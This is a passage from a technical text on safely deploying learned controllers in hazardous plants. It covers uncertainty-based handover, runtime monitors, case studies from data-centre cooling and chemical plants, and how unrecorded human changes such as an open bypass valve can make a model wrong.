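*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025), a study from Furtwangen University in Germany, combines several of these tests to inspect steel surfaces. Two neural networks of different designs sort each image into "no defect" or one of four kinds of defect. The system flags the image for a person if the networks classify it differently or if either result is too uncertain. The system measures uncertainty by running a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and calculating how much its answers vary.

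At first the networks were 88% and 85% accurate, and the warnings flagged 1,665 images. About a third of these had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the images without warnings. The researchers retrained the networks on images altered to imitate such variation, which raised their accuracy to about 97% and 98%. They also added brightness limits, a simple form of novelty detection. In the final test the combined system was about 96% accurate. Only six of its errors triggered no warning, and two of those, about 0.03% of the images, were defective parts that would have passed inspection.

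That would mean the warnings caught a few hundred errors and missed six, far better than the 60 out of 100 in the worked example. However, the researchers had already used the same test images to find the networks' weaknesses before retraining them, so the result probably overstates how well the warnings work. They did not test the system on a live inspection line or measure how often reviewers give the right answer. The first round also flagged 1,665 images, roughly a quarter of the test set, and an inspection line that sent that share of its output to people would not save much labour.

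The researchers also suggest setting different thresholds for different defects, so that fewer defective parts pass, though more good ones are rejected. In the threshold rule, this means giving a missed defect a larger L. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not yet handle long-term drift, and Jourdan and colleagues found that confidence estimates were least reliable under such drift.

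### Hard limits and runtime monitors

The tests so far depend on the model or its data, but two other safeguards work without any knowledge of the model's internals. A hard limit, such as the operating envelope's minimum water flow for the vessel, applies to each command. A runtime monitor tracks the state of the plant and replaces the learned model with a simpler, trusted controller when the plant gets too close to danger. The vessel needs both, because a flow held at the minimum is allowed every time but still lets the contents slowly warm.

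It is tempting to set the monitor just below the trip, at perhaps 11 K above normal. That would be too late. Suppose again that each kelvin of warming adds 50 kW, and that the fallback can open the valve far enough to remove 1,200 kW. At 4 K above normal the reaction itself produces 1,200 kW, and beyond that point the fallback can no longer bring the temperature down. The changeover takes time as well. If the valve needs 30 seconds and the vessel gets no cooling meanwhile, the temperature rises by up to

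1,200 ÷ 25,000 × 30 ≈ 1.4 K.

The monitor therefore has to act at about 2.5 K above normal, before the alarm at 3 K. The threshold depends on how much the fallback can still recover from, and engineers have to work that out for the fallback as it actually is, including any slow valve or weak pump.

Software engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. It is appealing because designers don't have to prove anything about the learned model. They only have to show that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller works from there, and both are small enough to analyse. The weak point is the shared equipment. If the temperature sensor reads low, the monitor, the fallback and the model may all be wrong together, so the trip keeps its own sensors. A very tight monitor setting will also cause frequent switching. To prevent control from passing back and forth, designers can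 leave the fallback in charge until a person restores the model.

### Switching without a jolt

A sudden change of controller can disturb the plant. While the learned model controls the valve, the vessel's idle PID loop may keep adding up temperature errors it cannot correct. If the accumulated error has raised the loop's output to 26 kg of coolant per second by the time it takes over, the flow jumps, the vessel cools abruptly and unreacted material may start to build up.

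Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle loop continually adjusts its stored sum so that its output matches the actual flow. Suppose the flow is 22.5 kg per second, the vessel is 0.5 K too warm and the loop adds 2 kg per second for each kelvin of present error. The present error then contributes 1 kg per second, so the loop sets its stored sum to 21.5. When it takes over, it starts from 22.5 and raises the flow gradually while the vessel stays too warm.

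If the model has left the valve in a dangerous position, the fallback should go straight to a flow that engineers know to be safe and make its gradual corrections from there. If the flow has fallen to 10 kg per second, for example, a fallback that starts smoothly from that level and raises the flow gradually loses the minutes it was meant to save.

### Learned control of cooling systems, 2018 to 2026

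The best-documented handover rules come from cooling systems. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, which operators then carried out. The operators reported that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' list of limits, and the local control system checked the action again on receiving it.

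If the system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to the conventional rules, and operators could switch out of AI control at any time. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30% after some months. They had kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about a later controller for two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The controller used 50 measurements to choose 12 settings, subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors would read afterwards. The researchers could guarantee only the constraints on actions, because software can discard a forbidden setting, whereas meeting the sensor constraints depends on a prediction.

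Ten neural networks made the predictions, and disagreement between them was treated as uncertainty. An action was allowed only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. With a limit of 45 °F, for example, a predicted 44.2 °F passes if the networks' standard deviation is 0.5 and fails if it is 1.0. The same amount of uncertainty could therefore rule out an action predicted to come close to the limit but not one predicted to stay well within it.

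The building's conventional controller took back control under any of these conditions:

- The AI had broken a constraint by more than the tolerated amount.
- No action was left that satisfied every constraint, or a software fault had prevented the AI from producing one.
- Staff at DeepMind or at Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

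After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Running out of permitted actions was a problem for the AI because the facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and some of those limits contradicted each other. The team sometimes learned of faults in the sensor data only because the AI had lost control, so an exit rule can also help people find problems elsewhere.

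The AI and the conventional controller ran the sites on alternate days for three months each. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Both broke some constraints, and the AI kept to them about as well as the conventional controller. In 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day, the AI deliberately favoured actions whose effects were uncertain, though only among those predicted to respect the limits. This would be hard to accept in a hazardous plant, but the AI needed varied data to learn from. When Luo and colleagues trained it on records from the conventional controller, which had hardly varied its settings, it often learned to ignore the settings altogether.

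*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes this work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Experiments have since become longer. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The owner first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. The cooling used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption, and temperatures stayed within their limits.

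Zhan and colleagues discouraged overheating mainly through training, by penalising high temperatures in the score the controller learned to maximise. A penalty makes a bad action less likely but does not block it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites work in which training by imitation, followed by correcting each unsafe action before it took effect, led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did. This favours a separate check between the model and the equipment, even for a model that has behaved well. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) still describes learned control in full-scale data centres as at an early stage.

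Process plants have started to use learned control too. The Japanese company ENEOS Materials formally adopted a learned controller at a chemical plant after testing it for about a year, through seasonal changes and regular maintenance, according to its supplier, Yokogawa (2023). At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learning agents now directly control the removal of acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. Early results showed 10% to 15% less use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its main control system with AI functions as standard, as announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

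The Fadhili announcement reports a significant drop in manual intervention by operators. It does not give the conditions under which the agents lose control or who may restore it, so outsiders cannot tell whether operators intervened less because the process ran better or because the handover rules rarely required them to.

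## How unrecorded human changes make a model wrong

The tests that hand a decision to a person work from data that the control system collects, and much of what people do in a plant never enters those data. A technician opens a hand valve, recalibrates a sensor or replaces a part early, and the model goes on calculating as before. One way to describe the problem is to write the outcome as

y = f(x, h),

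where y is what happens in the plant, x is the data the model receives, and h is what people did that those data do not show. On the cooled vessel, y is how fast the temperature rises or falls, x is the temperatures and the flow meter's reading, and h is the flow through the bypass pipe.

The model never receives h, so it can only relate x to y. If engineers fit it to minimise its squared error, the best it can learn is an average:

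g(x) = the average of f(x, h) over the values of h that accompanied x in the training data.

This average depends on both physics, which determines f, and people's habits, which determine the values of h that occurred with each x. If the habits change, g becomes wrong, even if the physics stays the same and the engineers fitted the model perfectly.

An action can be in the plant's records and still be missing from the model's input x. A BASF (2018) presentation about raising the yield of a plant in Antwerp lists a database of sensor readings, a separate database of laboratory results, and a logbook in which operators type what they did and when. A model fitted only to the sensor database would miss everything in the logbook.

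A model can still work when human changes, h, are not recorded. *Data Science Applications for Process Improvement at Dupont* describes a polymer process in which the amount of monomer (the starting material) that a batch needs varies with raw material quality and operator behaviour. The model predicts from the batch's viscosity so far, the reactor temperature and the mixing speed, and it reduced the number of monomer additions by 20%. The viscosity probably already reflects much of what the operator and the raw material did to the batch. Problems arise when the recorded inputs, x, do not reflect such effects, or when the way they reflect them changes.

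### When people change something after training

The vessel's crew opened the bypass to service the flow meter and forgot to close it. It stayed open throughout the months when the training data was collected, carrying 6 kg of water per second that the meter did not measure. The reaction needs 23.9 kg per second, so the meter showed 23.9 − 6 = 17.9 while the temperature held steady. The model learned that a reading of 17.9 is enough. An operator on a round later found the valve open and closed it.

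| Situation | Through the meter (kg/s) | Through the bypass (kg/s) | Heat removed (kW) | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training period, bypass open | 17.9 | 6 | 1,000 | Steady |
| Bypass closed, model's setting unchanged | 17.9 | 0 | 749 | Rises 0.60 K a minute |
| Bypass closed, correct setting | 23.9 | 0 | 1,000 | Steady |

The model's setting now removes 251 kW too little heat, the same shortfall as in the earlier low-flow example. Without any other correction, the vessel would reach its trip point in about 20 minutes. The operator did nothing wrong by closing the valve, which returned the plant to its intended state. The model was wrong because it had learned from the plant while it was faulty.

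If the bypass had been open for only 30% of the training period, at random times, the model would have learned an average requirement of 23.9 − 0.3 × 6 = 22.1 kg per second. That flow would remove 75 kW too little when the bypass is closed and 176 kW too much when it is open.

Ordinary maintenance can have the same effect. A temperature sensor that read 1 K low during training will read 1 K higher after a technician recalibrates it. The vessel is no warmer, but the model responds as if it were and adds water. *Change-point detection in wind turbine SCADA data for robust condition monitoring* (Letzgus, 2020) shows a wind turbine gearbox bearing that ran clearly hotter after technicians exchanged a cooling fluid during scheduled maintenance. A model of the bearing's normal temperature, fitted before that visit, would have reported a fault from then on.

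A bypassed interlock can also make a model wrong. An interlock is an automatic rule that prevents an action until some condition holds, such as starting a pump only when its outlet valve is open. If the interlock worked throughout the training period, the data contain no starts against a closed valve. If someone later bypasses it for a test and forgets to restore it, the pump can start against a closed valve, but the model will predict a normal start.

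### When a habit in the training data looks like physics

Sometimes h varies systematically during training. Say the crew often throttle the metered line to work on it, and each time they open the bypass just enough to make up the lost flow. The records then contain metered flows from 17.9 to 23.9 kg per second, and the temperature is steady across that range. In a model fitted to these records, the metered flow will have no effect on the temperature.

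A little algebra shows how this happens. Near normal conditions the rate of warming is roughly a straight-line function of both flows:

rate of warming = a + βx + γh,

where x is the metered flow, h is the bypass flow and a is a constant. Each additional kilogram per second cools the vessel by 41.8 ÷ 25,000 K per second, or 0.10 K a minute, whichever pipe it takes, so β and γ are both −0.10. If h changes on average by δ for each unit of x, a model that receives only x learns the slope

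β + γδ.

The crew open the bypass by exactly as much as they throttle the metered line, so δ = −1 and the learned slope is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0. If they replaced only half of the lost flow, the learned slope would be −0.05, and the model would underestimate the effect of cooling water by half.

Such a model predicts very well as long as the crew keep their habit. But if the plant lets the model choose the flow to save pumping energy, it will lower the flow, since the records show no harm in that. The vessel then warms because nobody opens the bypass this time.

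Statisticians call such records happenstance data because they come from normal plant operation, not an experiment. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warns that a regression on them may be useful for prediction but "totally misleading" about causes. Training slides from the process-analysis company ProSensus (2008) apply the same distinction to plant models. A soft sensor or monitoring model requires only that future data follow the same pattern as past data. A model for control or optimisation must represent causal relations, and estimating the effect of a particular input requires data in which that input varied independently of the others.

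The model's predictions may become less accurate when it moves from advisory to closed-loop mode. In advisory mode, operators carry out each change and may open the bypass as they always have. In closed-loop mode, the model changes the flow without them, so they may stop opening the bypass, the habit that made its predictions accurate. A year of accurate advice is therefore weaker evidence for closed-loop control than it appears.

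Substituted materials can create false relations too. Cooling water is warmer in summer and removes less heat. If the crew switch to a slower-reacting grade of raw material every summer to compensate, the data will show little effect from warm cooling water. The model will be badly wrong in the first summer when the slower grade is out of stock.

### When people's rescues hide failures

People also intervene because something is about to fail, and if they prevent the failure, it never appears in the data. For example, technicians find strong vibration on 100 pumps. They replace the bearings on the 90 that worry them most and leave the other ten alone, one of which fails. If they had left all 100 alone, 40 would have failed. If the model's data don't include the replacements, they show 100 cases of strong vibration and one failure, so the model estimates the risk at 1% instead of 40%. The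 model's recommendation would then be to stop replacing bearings early. This would save the plant money at first, but pumps would later begin to fail.

Failures are already scarce in plant data. Letzgus notes that turbine records consist mostly of healthy operation, with few faults or none. *Ensuring the Robustness and Reliability of Data-Driven Knowledge Discovery Models* (Tripathi, Muhr and colleagues, 2020) describes the same shortage in tests of new engines, where so few are defective that a model tends to classify a faulty engine as good. Rescues make matters worse because people step in where the danger looks greatest, which leaves the data with failures from the cases that looked mild.

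An operator who sees the vessel's temperature climbing might open the bypass for ten minutes and then close it. The records would show a low metered flow, a rising temperature and then a recovery with no recorded cause. A model trained on enough of these episodes would learn that the vessel recovers by itself.

A bypassed interlock can also make a model wrong. If operators disable a high-level interlock during every start-up and watch the tank themselves, closing the feed by hand when necessary, the data will contain many high levels but no trips or overflows. A model trained on these data would rate a high level as safe, though it was safe only because operators were watching the tank and ready to close the feed.

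### How feedback hides the error

If a vessel warmed by 0.60 K a minute after someone closed the bypass, people would soon notice. But plants often add a feedback loop that uses the measured temperature to correct the model's setting. When the bypass closes, the vessel warms slightly, the loop adds water until the meter shows 23.9 kg per second, and the temperature returns to normal. No temperature alarm sounds, even though the model's setting is still 6 kg per second too low.

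The vessel has lost spare cooling. With its control valve fully open, the metered line carries about 28.7 kg per second and removes 1,200 kW. The open bypass used to remove another 251 kW, making about 1,450 kW in total. If the reaction surged to 1,300 kW during the training period, the loop could remove the heat, and the model learned that such surges pass. After the bypass closes, the same surge leaves the vessel 100 kW short of cooling even with the valve fully open. The vessel then warms by 0.24 K a minute, reaching the alarm after about 12 minutes and the trip after 50, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms.

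Before the surge, the only sign of trouble is the position of the control valve. At normal production it used to pass 62% of its full flow and now passes 83%. An operator could notice this, but the valve also opens further whenever production rises, so it is easy to attribute the change to higher production.

A feedback loop can't correct an error in its own measurement, and if the measurement comes from a soft sensor, the loop makes matters worse. Suppose a change of supplier makes a soft sensor overestimate a product's purity by two percentage points. The loop lowers the real purity by two points to keep the estimate on target, so the control-room screen shows the target value throughout. Operators may not find out until the next laboratory result, perhaps a shift later. In *Performance Change Recovery in Soft-Sensor Control Loops*, Zhai and Shardt trace this loss of performance to differences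 between the soft sensor and the current plant.

### Why watching the inputs is not enough

Engineers use the word drift for two changes that need different checks. Jourdan and colleagues define it as a difference between training and operation in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x, y). That distribution is a product of two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each combination of readings occurs. P(y | x) describes how likely each outcome in the plant is, given those readings. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) calls a change in the inputs data drift, and gives a new material supplier and a drifting sensor as examples. It uses concept drift for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, as when a heat exchanger fouls or a pump wears. A single event can cause both, for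 instance if the new supplier's material also reacts faster.

Input monitoring tests only the distribution of the inputs, P(x). Just after the operator closes the vessel's bypass, the meter still shows 17.9 kg per second and the temperature is still normal, as in training. But those readings are now followed by a temperature rise of 0.60 K a minute instead of a steady temperature. Any test that uses only the current readings, including the model's confidence, will give the same result as it did the day before.

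When the feedback loop is running, the metered flow changes to 23.9 kg per second. But the training data also contain that flow, from busy periods when the reaction produced 1,250 kW and the bypass was open. If a monitor has only the temperatures and the flow, the readings look like those of a busy period. If it also had the production rate, it could detect that the flow was too high for the amount of product. The choice of inputs therefore determines which human changes a monitor can detect.

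Comparing predictions with outcomes is a better test, since it would expose the closed bypass, but it does not expose an error that people's actions are still hiding. In the pump example, the model predicts that 1% of strongly vibrating pumps will fail, and 1% do, because the technicians keep replacing bearings. The predictions will match the outcomes until the plant follows the model's advice. Similarly, a model that treats the metered flow as irrelevant will pass every comparison while the crew keep adjusting the bypass.

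### How corrections bias the next model

The usual response to a model that has gone wrong is to retrain it on recent data, which include operators' responses to its mistakes. In the pulp mills that Faubel and colleagues describe, operators accept or reject the model's recommended actions, and user feedback can trigger retraining. This feedback is valuable because operators know things about the plant that no sensor measures, but it can also bring h into the next model, labelled as the right answer.

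One problem is that a recommendation operators leave unchanged looks like one they approved. If a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, the operators might correct 30 of those and also change ten good ones for the worse. Engineers who treat the final actions as correct will train the next model on 80 wrong answers. A model that reproduced the operators' actions perfectly would score 100% against that record but be right 92% of the time. This is better than the first model's 90%, but the test would not reveal the remaining errors, which are the ones operators find hardest to notice.

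Operators also disagree with one another. Tripathi and colleagues report that operators on different shifts or at different sites sometimes label the same type of data, and that they sometimes do so by intuition, without a strict protocol. If the night shift on the vessel prefers to run 1 kg per second more water than the day shift, a model that receives the time of day may learn that the reaction needs more cooling at night.

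Small corrections can build up over several rounds of retraining. Suppose the vessel's crew prefer a little more cooling than the model provides and open the bypass to add 1 kg per second. The feedback loop then reduces the metered flow from 23.9 to 22.9. The measurements used for retraining are all accurate, but they omit the bypass flow, so 22.9 appears to be enough. The retrained model sets the flow to 22.9, the crew think this looks low, and they open the bypass a little further. After three rounds the model's setting is 20.9, which is enough only because the bypass supplies another 3 kg per second. If someone closes the bypass, the vessel is 125 kW short of cooling.

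Robot researchers face a similar problem. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that when a person takes over from a robot that is making a mistake, the takeover becomes corrective training data. They warn that training can reinforce the error if the robot's check on success is faulty, and that a learned fix may stop working once someone replaces the gripper. These robots handle objects rather than run process plants, but the vessel's model would depend on its bypass much as the robot's fix depends on its gripper.

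Retraining can also be the wrong remedy. *An embedded KPI-based advisory framework for monitoring and diagnosis* (Shahid, Zabiri and Taqvi, 2025) reports that plants often misclassify soft-sensor faults and retrain models needlessly because they lack clear guidance on how to respond. If the real fault is a drifting thermometer, retraining fits the model to the thermometer's wrong readings, and the model becomes wrong again when a technician repairs the thermometer. But *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) lists failure to retrain among risky practices in manufacturing. Engineers need to know what changed before they retrain, and the model's data often don't contain that information.

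### What researchers have measured

The best count of such changes comes from wind power. Letzgus examined 600 signals, mostly temperatures, from 33 turbines at three sites over about two and a half years, and marked where each signal's behaviour changed, using visual inspection, log files, information about major maintenance and comparisons with neighbouring turbines. Exactly a third of all the signals, and more than half of the gearbox signals, had at least one change. Letzgus adds that the analyst who builds a model rarely learns the cause of a change.

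Both faults and maintenance caused these changes, so people altered at most a third of the signals. Letzgus thinks permanent changes are more likely to come from preventive maintenance or new control settings, while temporary ones often begin with a fault and end with its repair. The count doesn't measure model accuracy, but Letzgus explains that a model trained on data spanning such a change fits several states of the machine at once, some possibly faulty, and so fails to describe normal behaviour.

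Process companies report the same general problem. Kano and Fujiwara (2013), in *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries*, used a questionnaire survey to identify the practical difficulties with soft sensors, and they list changes in process characteristics and operating conditions first. In *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, Chen, Castillo and colleagues, from Dow and McMaster University, write that soft sensors lose accuracy over time for several reasons, including changed operating conditions. Neither finding separates changes people made from changes in the equipment or raw materials that happened on their own.

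The evidence is most limited on the effect of operators. Jourdan and colleagues list differences in operator preferences and training among the sources of drift, along with sensor recalibration and changes in factory layout, but their gas-sensor experiment did not measure the effect of operators. Tripathi and colleagues mention considerable variation from unknown sources in experiments on sintering, which fuses powder into solid parts. People may have caused some of that variation, but the data do not show whether they did.

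None of these studies measures how much accuracy a model in a hazardous plant lost because of a particular unrecorded action. This is hard to measure because someone must first find the action, usually by matching a logbook or a technician's memory to a shift in the data. There is little doubt that unrecorded actions can make a model wrong, since this follows from simple heat balances and averages. Nobody can yet say how often it happens or how large the errors usually are. A plant owner would be wise not to treat the lack of reported cases as evidence that such errors are rare.

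### The state estimator in the 2003 blackout

One failure in grid monitoring shows what can happen when a model has the wrong configuration of the equipment it describes. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, describes how the regional grid coordinator MISO lost the use of its state estimator that afternoon. The estimator used a set of equations describing the network, including which lines were in service, rather than a learned model. It combined these equations with measurements to calculate voltages and power flows across the region. Other software used the results to work out whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or power station.

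At about 12:15 the estimator's results disagreed with the measurements by more than the acceptable error. A line in Indiana was out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status in the estimator. An analyst corrected the status and had a good result by 13:00. To investigate the problem, the analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and forgot to switch it back on. Thinking the system was back to normal, the analyst went to lunch.

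Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because a line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line was the responsibility of PJM, a neighbouring coordinator, and its status was also not linked automatically to MISO's estimator. At 15:09 an engineer who suspected that line asked about it, and MISO's operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption, until the operator telephoned PJM. The estimator and the software that depended on it were fully automatic again by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

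The estimator's failure was only one of the causes. FirstEnergy, the utility in northern Ohio where the trouble developed, had lost its control-room alarms shortly after 14:14 without its operators noticing. They used their outdated information to dismiss warnings from others. The line in southern Ohio had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. According to the investigators, it mattered only because its wrong status helped to disable the tool MISO could have used to recognise the danger.

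MISO could see its error more easily than the owner of a learned model would, because power flows obey physical laws and a wrong line status produced a visible mismatch between the equations and the measurements. The vessel's model contains no such equations, and with the bypass closed it would have given another plausible flow. Even with that warning, MISO's staff needed about 45 minutes to correct the first line's status and about 50 to identify the second line.

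Coordinators across the eastern grid also relied on a shared data exchange to learn which lines and power stations were out of service. At the time, no rule set how quickly owners had to report a change. Some reported changes immediately, and others updated their entries once a day.

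## Recording and detecting changes to the plant

People can record each change to the plant as they make it, and engineers can search the data for signs of unrecorded changes. A record is better because it gives the cause and can reach the model's owner before the work starts. But busy people may forget to record a change, so a plant needs both methods.

### Management of change

Hazardous plants already have a formal procedure for recording changes, called management of change. In the United States, a federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires it for processes holding more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the rule's current text, requires the employer to settle five things before any change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who must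 authorise it. The employer must then inform and train the affected operators, maintenance staff and contractors before the process restarts, and update any drawings, safe limits and procedures that the change has made wrong.

The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that meets the design specification. Guidance attached to the rule lists new raw materials, different processing conditions, revised computer programs and altered alarms as changes. Operators may adjust the process within its written limits, but running it outside those limits requires a review.

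For a minor, well-understood change, the guidance accepts a checklist reviewed by one authorised person. A complex change may need a hazard study and approval from operations, maintenance and safety. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, a chemical engineer's account of current practice, adds that the people assessing the risk should be independent of whoever proposed the change.

Temporary changes need an expiry date because, as the guidance warns, they tend to become permanent. When a change expires, the crew put the equipment back as it was and close the form. Mundy suggests that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are overdue. On the cooled vessel, a form for the open bypass might have expired at the end of the shift, and the valve would have been on the overdue list the next morning.

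### The Flixborough bypass

The classic case is the explosion that killed 28 people at a chemical works at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the court of inquiry's report, attributes the explosion to a modification to a well-designed plant. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through six reactors in a row. In late March, staff found a crack about six feet long in the fifth reactor. They decided to remove that reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe.

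The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, so the pipe had to be bent to connect them. It had flexible bellows at each end. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure. Nobody calculated the sideways forces on the bellows or consulted the manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe was finished the day after the decision.

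The new assembly held for about two months, then burst at a higher pressure and temperature than it had previously been exposed to, though no higher than careful operators could be expected to allow. The plant's safety valves were set to open at 11 kg/cm², which was right for the original plant, but the new assembly could burst well below that pressure, so the valves could not protect it. A review of a change must therefore cover both the altered part and the protections around it.

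The change also made an old habit risky. During start-up, at least one technician used to let the pressure rise slightly above normal before venting it. The inquiry considered this harmless in the plant as designed. A model trained on those start-ups would have classified such pressures as safe, which would have been correct until the end of March.

The crack came from an earlier change that nobody had reviewed. Staff had used cooling water to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane, and nitrates in the treated water had attacked the steel. Mundy doubts that a review would have caught this unless it included both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion.

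The works engineer had left early in the year, and no one remaining on site was qualified to judge the pipe. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA management of change matter if I don't run a refinery*, a law firm's guide, cites a 2009 memorandum in which the US workplace safety regulator explained when changes of personnel need the same review as changes of equipment. For a learned model, the important departure may be that of the only engineer who knows what its training data covered.

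### What a learned model adds to the form

The usual form is designed to establish whether the altered plant is safe, not whether its data still mean what they did when the model was trained. A new flow meter of the same type is a replacement in kind, but if the old one read 3% low, the model was trained on low readings. Each model therefore needs a list of the equipment and practices it depends on. The table gives part of such a list for the vessel.

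| What the model depends on | A change that would make it wrong | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| The meter measures all the cooling water | Someone opens or closes the bypass | The technician servicing the meter |
| The thermometers read as they did in training | Recalibration | The instrument technician |
| The raw material reacts at its usual rate | A different grade or supplier | The buyer or shift supervisor |
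| The jacket transfers heat as before | Fouling or cleaning | The maintenance crew |
| Nobody offsets the model's moves by hand | A new habit on one shift | The operators on that shift |

Few of these people would think of their work as changing a model, so every change form should include a question about whether the work affects anything on a model's list. If it does, the model's owner should decide before the work starts whether the model keeps control, only advises or is switched off until someone has tested it. Staff should repeat this check when a temporary change ends. The vessel's model went wrong when an operator closed the bypass, which would have looked like the end of the problem. Retraining a model also needs a change form, because it revises a computer program.

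The plant also needs a log that links each recommendation to what people did about it and what happened next. One entry for the vessel might contain these events:

- 09:00: model version 7 recommends 22.5 kg of water per second.
- 09:02: the operator raises this to 23.5, approves it and notes that the temperature is creeping up.
- 09:02: the control system sends the command and the valve moves.
- 09:10: a technician opens the bypass under change form 214.
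- 09:30: the vessel is 0.4 K below normal.

Plants often keep these facts in separate systems, so the entries need a shared reference number and synchronised clocks. If one clock is ten minutes slow, the vessel may appear to have cooled before anyone touched the bypass. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robots and other machines by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends a similar record that includes the hardware and software versions in use and a verified outcome.

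With a linked log, engineers can separate recommendations that operators checked from those they left unchanged without checking. They can also mark the pumps that kept running only because technicians replaced a bearing.

### Why people leave changes unrecorded

The Flixborough inquiry found that the wish to restart production led managers to overlook the hazards, though none knowingly took a risk, and that the area engineer's excessive workload led him into error. Recording changes also takes longest when there is least time for it. Plants run through nights and weekends, when, as Mundy points out, the full engineering staff may not be there to review changes. If the procedure is slow, people may try to get round it.

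Fear of blame also keeps people from reporting changes. An operator who finds a bypass that should have been closed last week can report it and get a colleague into trouble, or close it and say nothing. Closing it without a report corrects the plant but makes the model inaccurate. In other cases, people see nothing to report because the new part meets the specification and the rule exempts it.

Mundy describes an emergency route in which competent people on shift approve an urgent change after a shortened review, with a full review as soon as possible afterwards. Under the US guidance, incident investigations should seek facts rather than blame, and plants could treat late change reports the same way. For replacements in kind, the model's owner needs only a one-line entry with the time and the part. These measures are sensible, but the advice comes from experience and includes no figures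 for how many more changes people report as a result.

When a valve matters a great deal, an automatic record is better than anyone's memory. A position switch on the vessel's bypass would record every opening and closing and give the model the information it lacks.

### Finding the missing water with a heat balance

Mass and energy balances can reveal a change that nobody recorded. Mass and energy are conserved, so if the measured amount entering a vessel does not equal the amount leaving plus the amount building up inside, a measurement is wrong or something is unmeasured. US plants covered by the rule and built after May 1992 must already have their design balances on file.

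For the vessel at a steady temperature, the water has to carry off all the heat of reaction. Engineers can estimate this heat from the feed rate and the chemistry, and measure how much the water warms between the jacket's inlet and outlet. The flow through the bypass is then

bypass flow = heat of reaction ÷ (4.18 × warming of the water) − metered flow.

With 1,000 kW, 10 K and a meter reading of 17.9 kg per second, this gives 23.9 − 17.9 = 6 kg per second. If engineers had run this check on the training data, they would have found the open bypass before fitting the model. When the vessel's temperature is changing, engineers first subtract the heat its contents are absorbing, which is 50 kW at, for example, 0.12 K a minute.

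Measurement errors limit what the balance can show. Suppose the typical error is 2% for the flow meter, 0.2 K for each of the two water thermometers and 3% for the heat of reaction. In terms of water flow these come to about 0.36, 0.68 and 0.72 kg per second. If they are independent, they combine as

√(0.36² + 0.68² + 0.72²) ≈ 1.05 kg per second.

An alarm set at three times this figure to avoid constant false alarms would sound only when the discrepancy reached about 3.1 kg per second. It would easily detect the missing 6 kg per second, but not the extra 1 kg per second if a crew had opened the bypass just enough to add that much.

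Plotting the balance over time lets engineers detect smaller changes, because a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads 0.2 K high, cancels out when they compare this week with last week. Averaging many readings reduces the random error, so a sudden step of 1 kg per second may become visible. A bypass that people open a little further every month is much harder to distinguish from a slowly ageing sensor.

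The balance also doesn't identify the cause. The open bypass, a meter that reads 25% low, and a reaction producing a quarter less heat than its feed rate implies would all give the same result. A second meter on the common pipe into the jacket would read 23.9, but one on the metered line would agree with the first and miss the bypass. *Physical AI* notes that estimates that share one bad calibration can all agree and all be wrong. Wang and Chiang (2019), in *Monitoring Chemical Processes Using Judicious Fusion of Multi-Rate Sensor Data*, propose combining sensors that report at different rates, since many things can impair a single sensor. The quickest check is often to send someone to look at the valve.

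### Samples, error charts and planned tests

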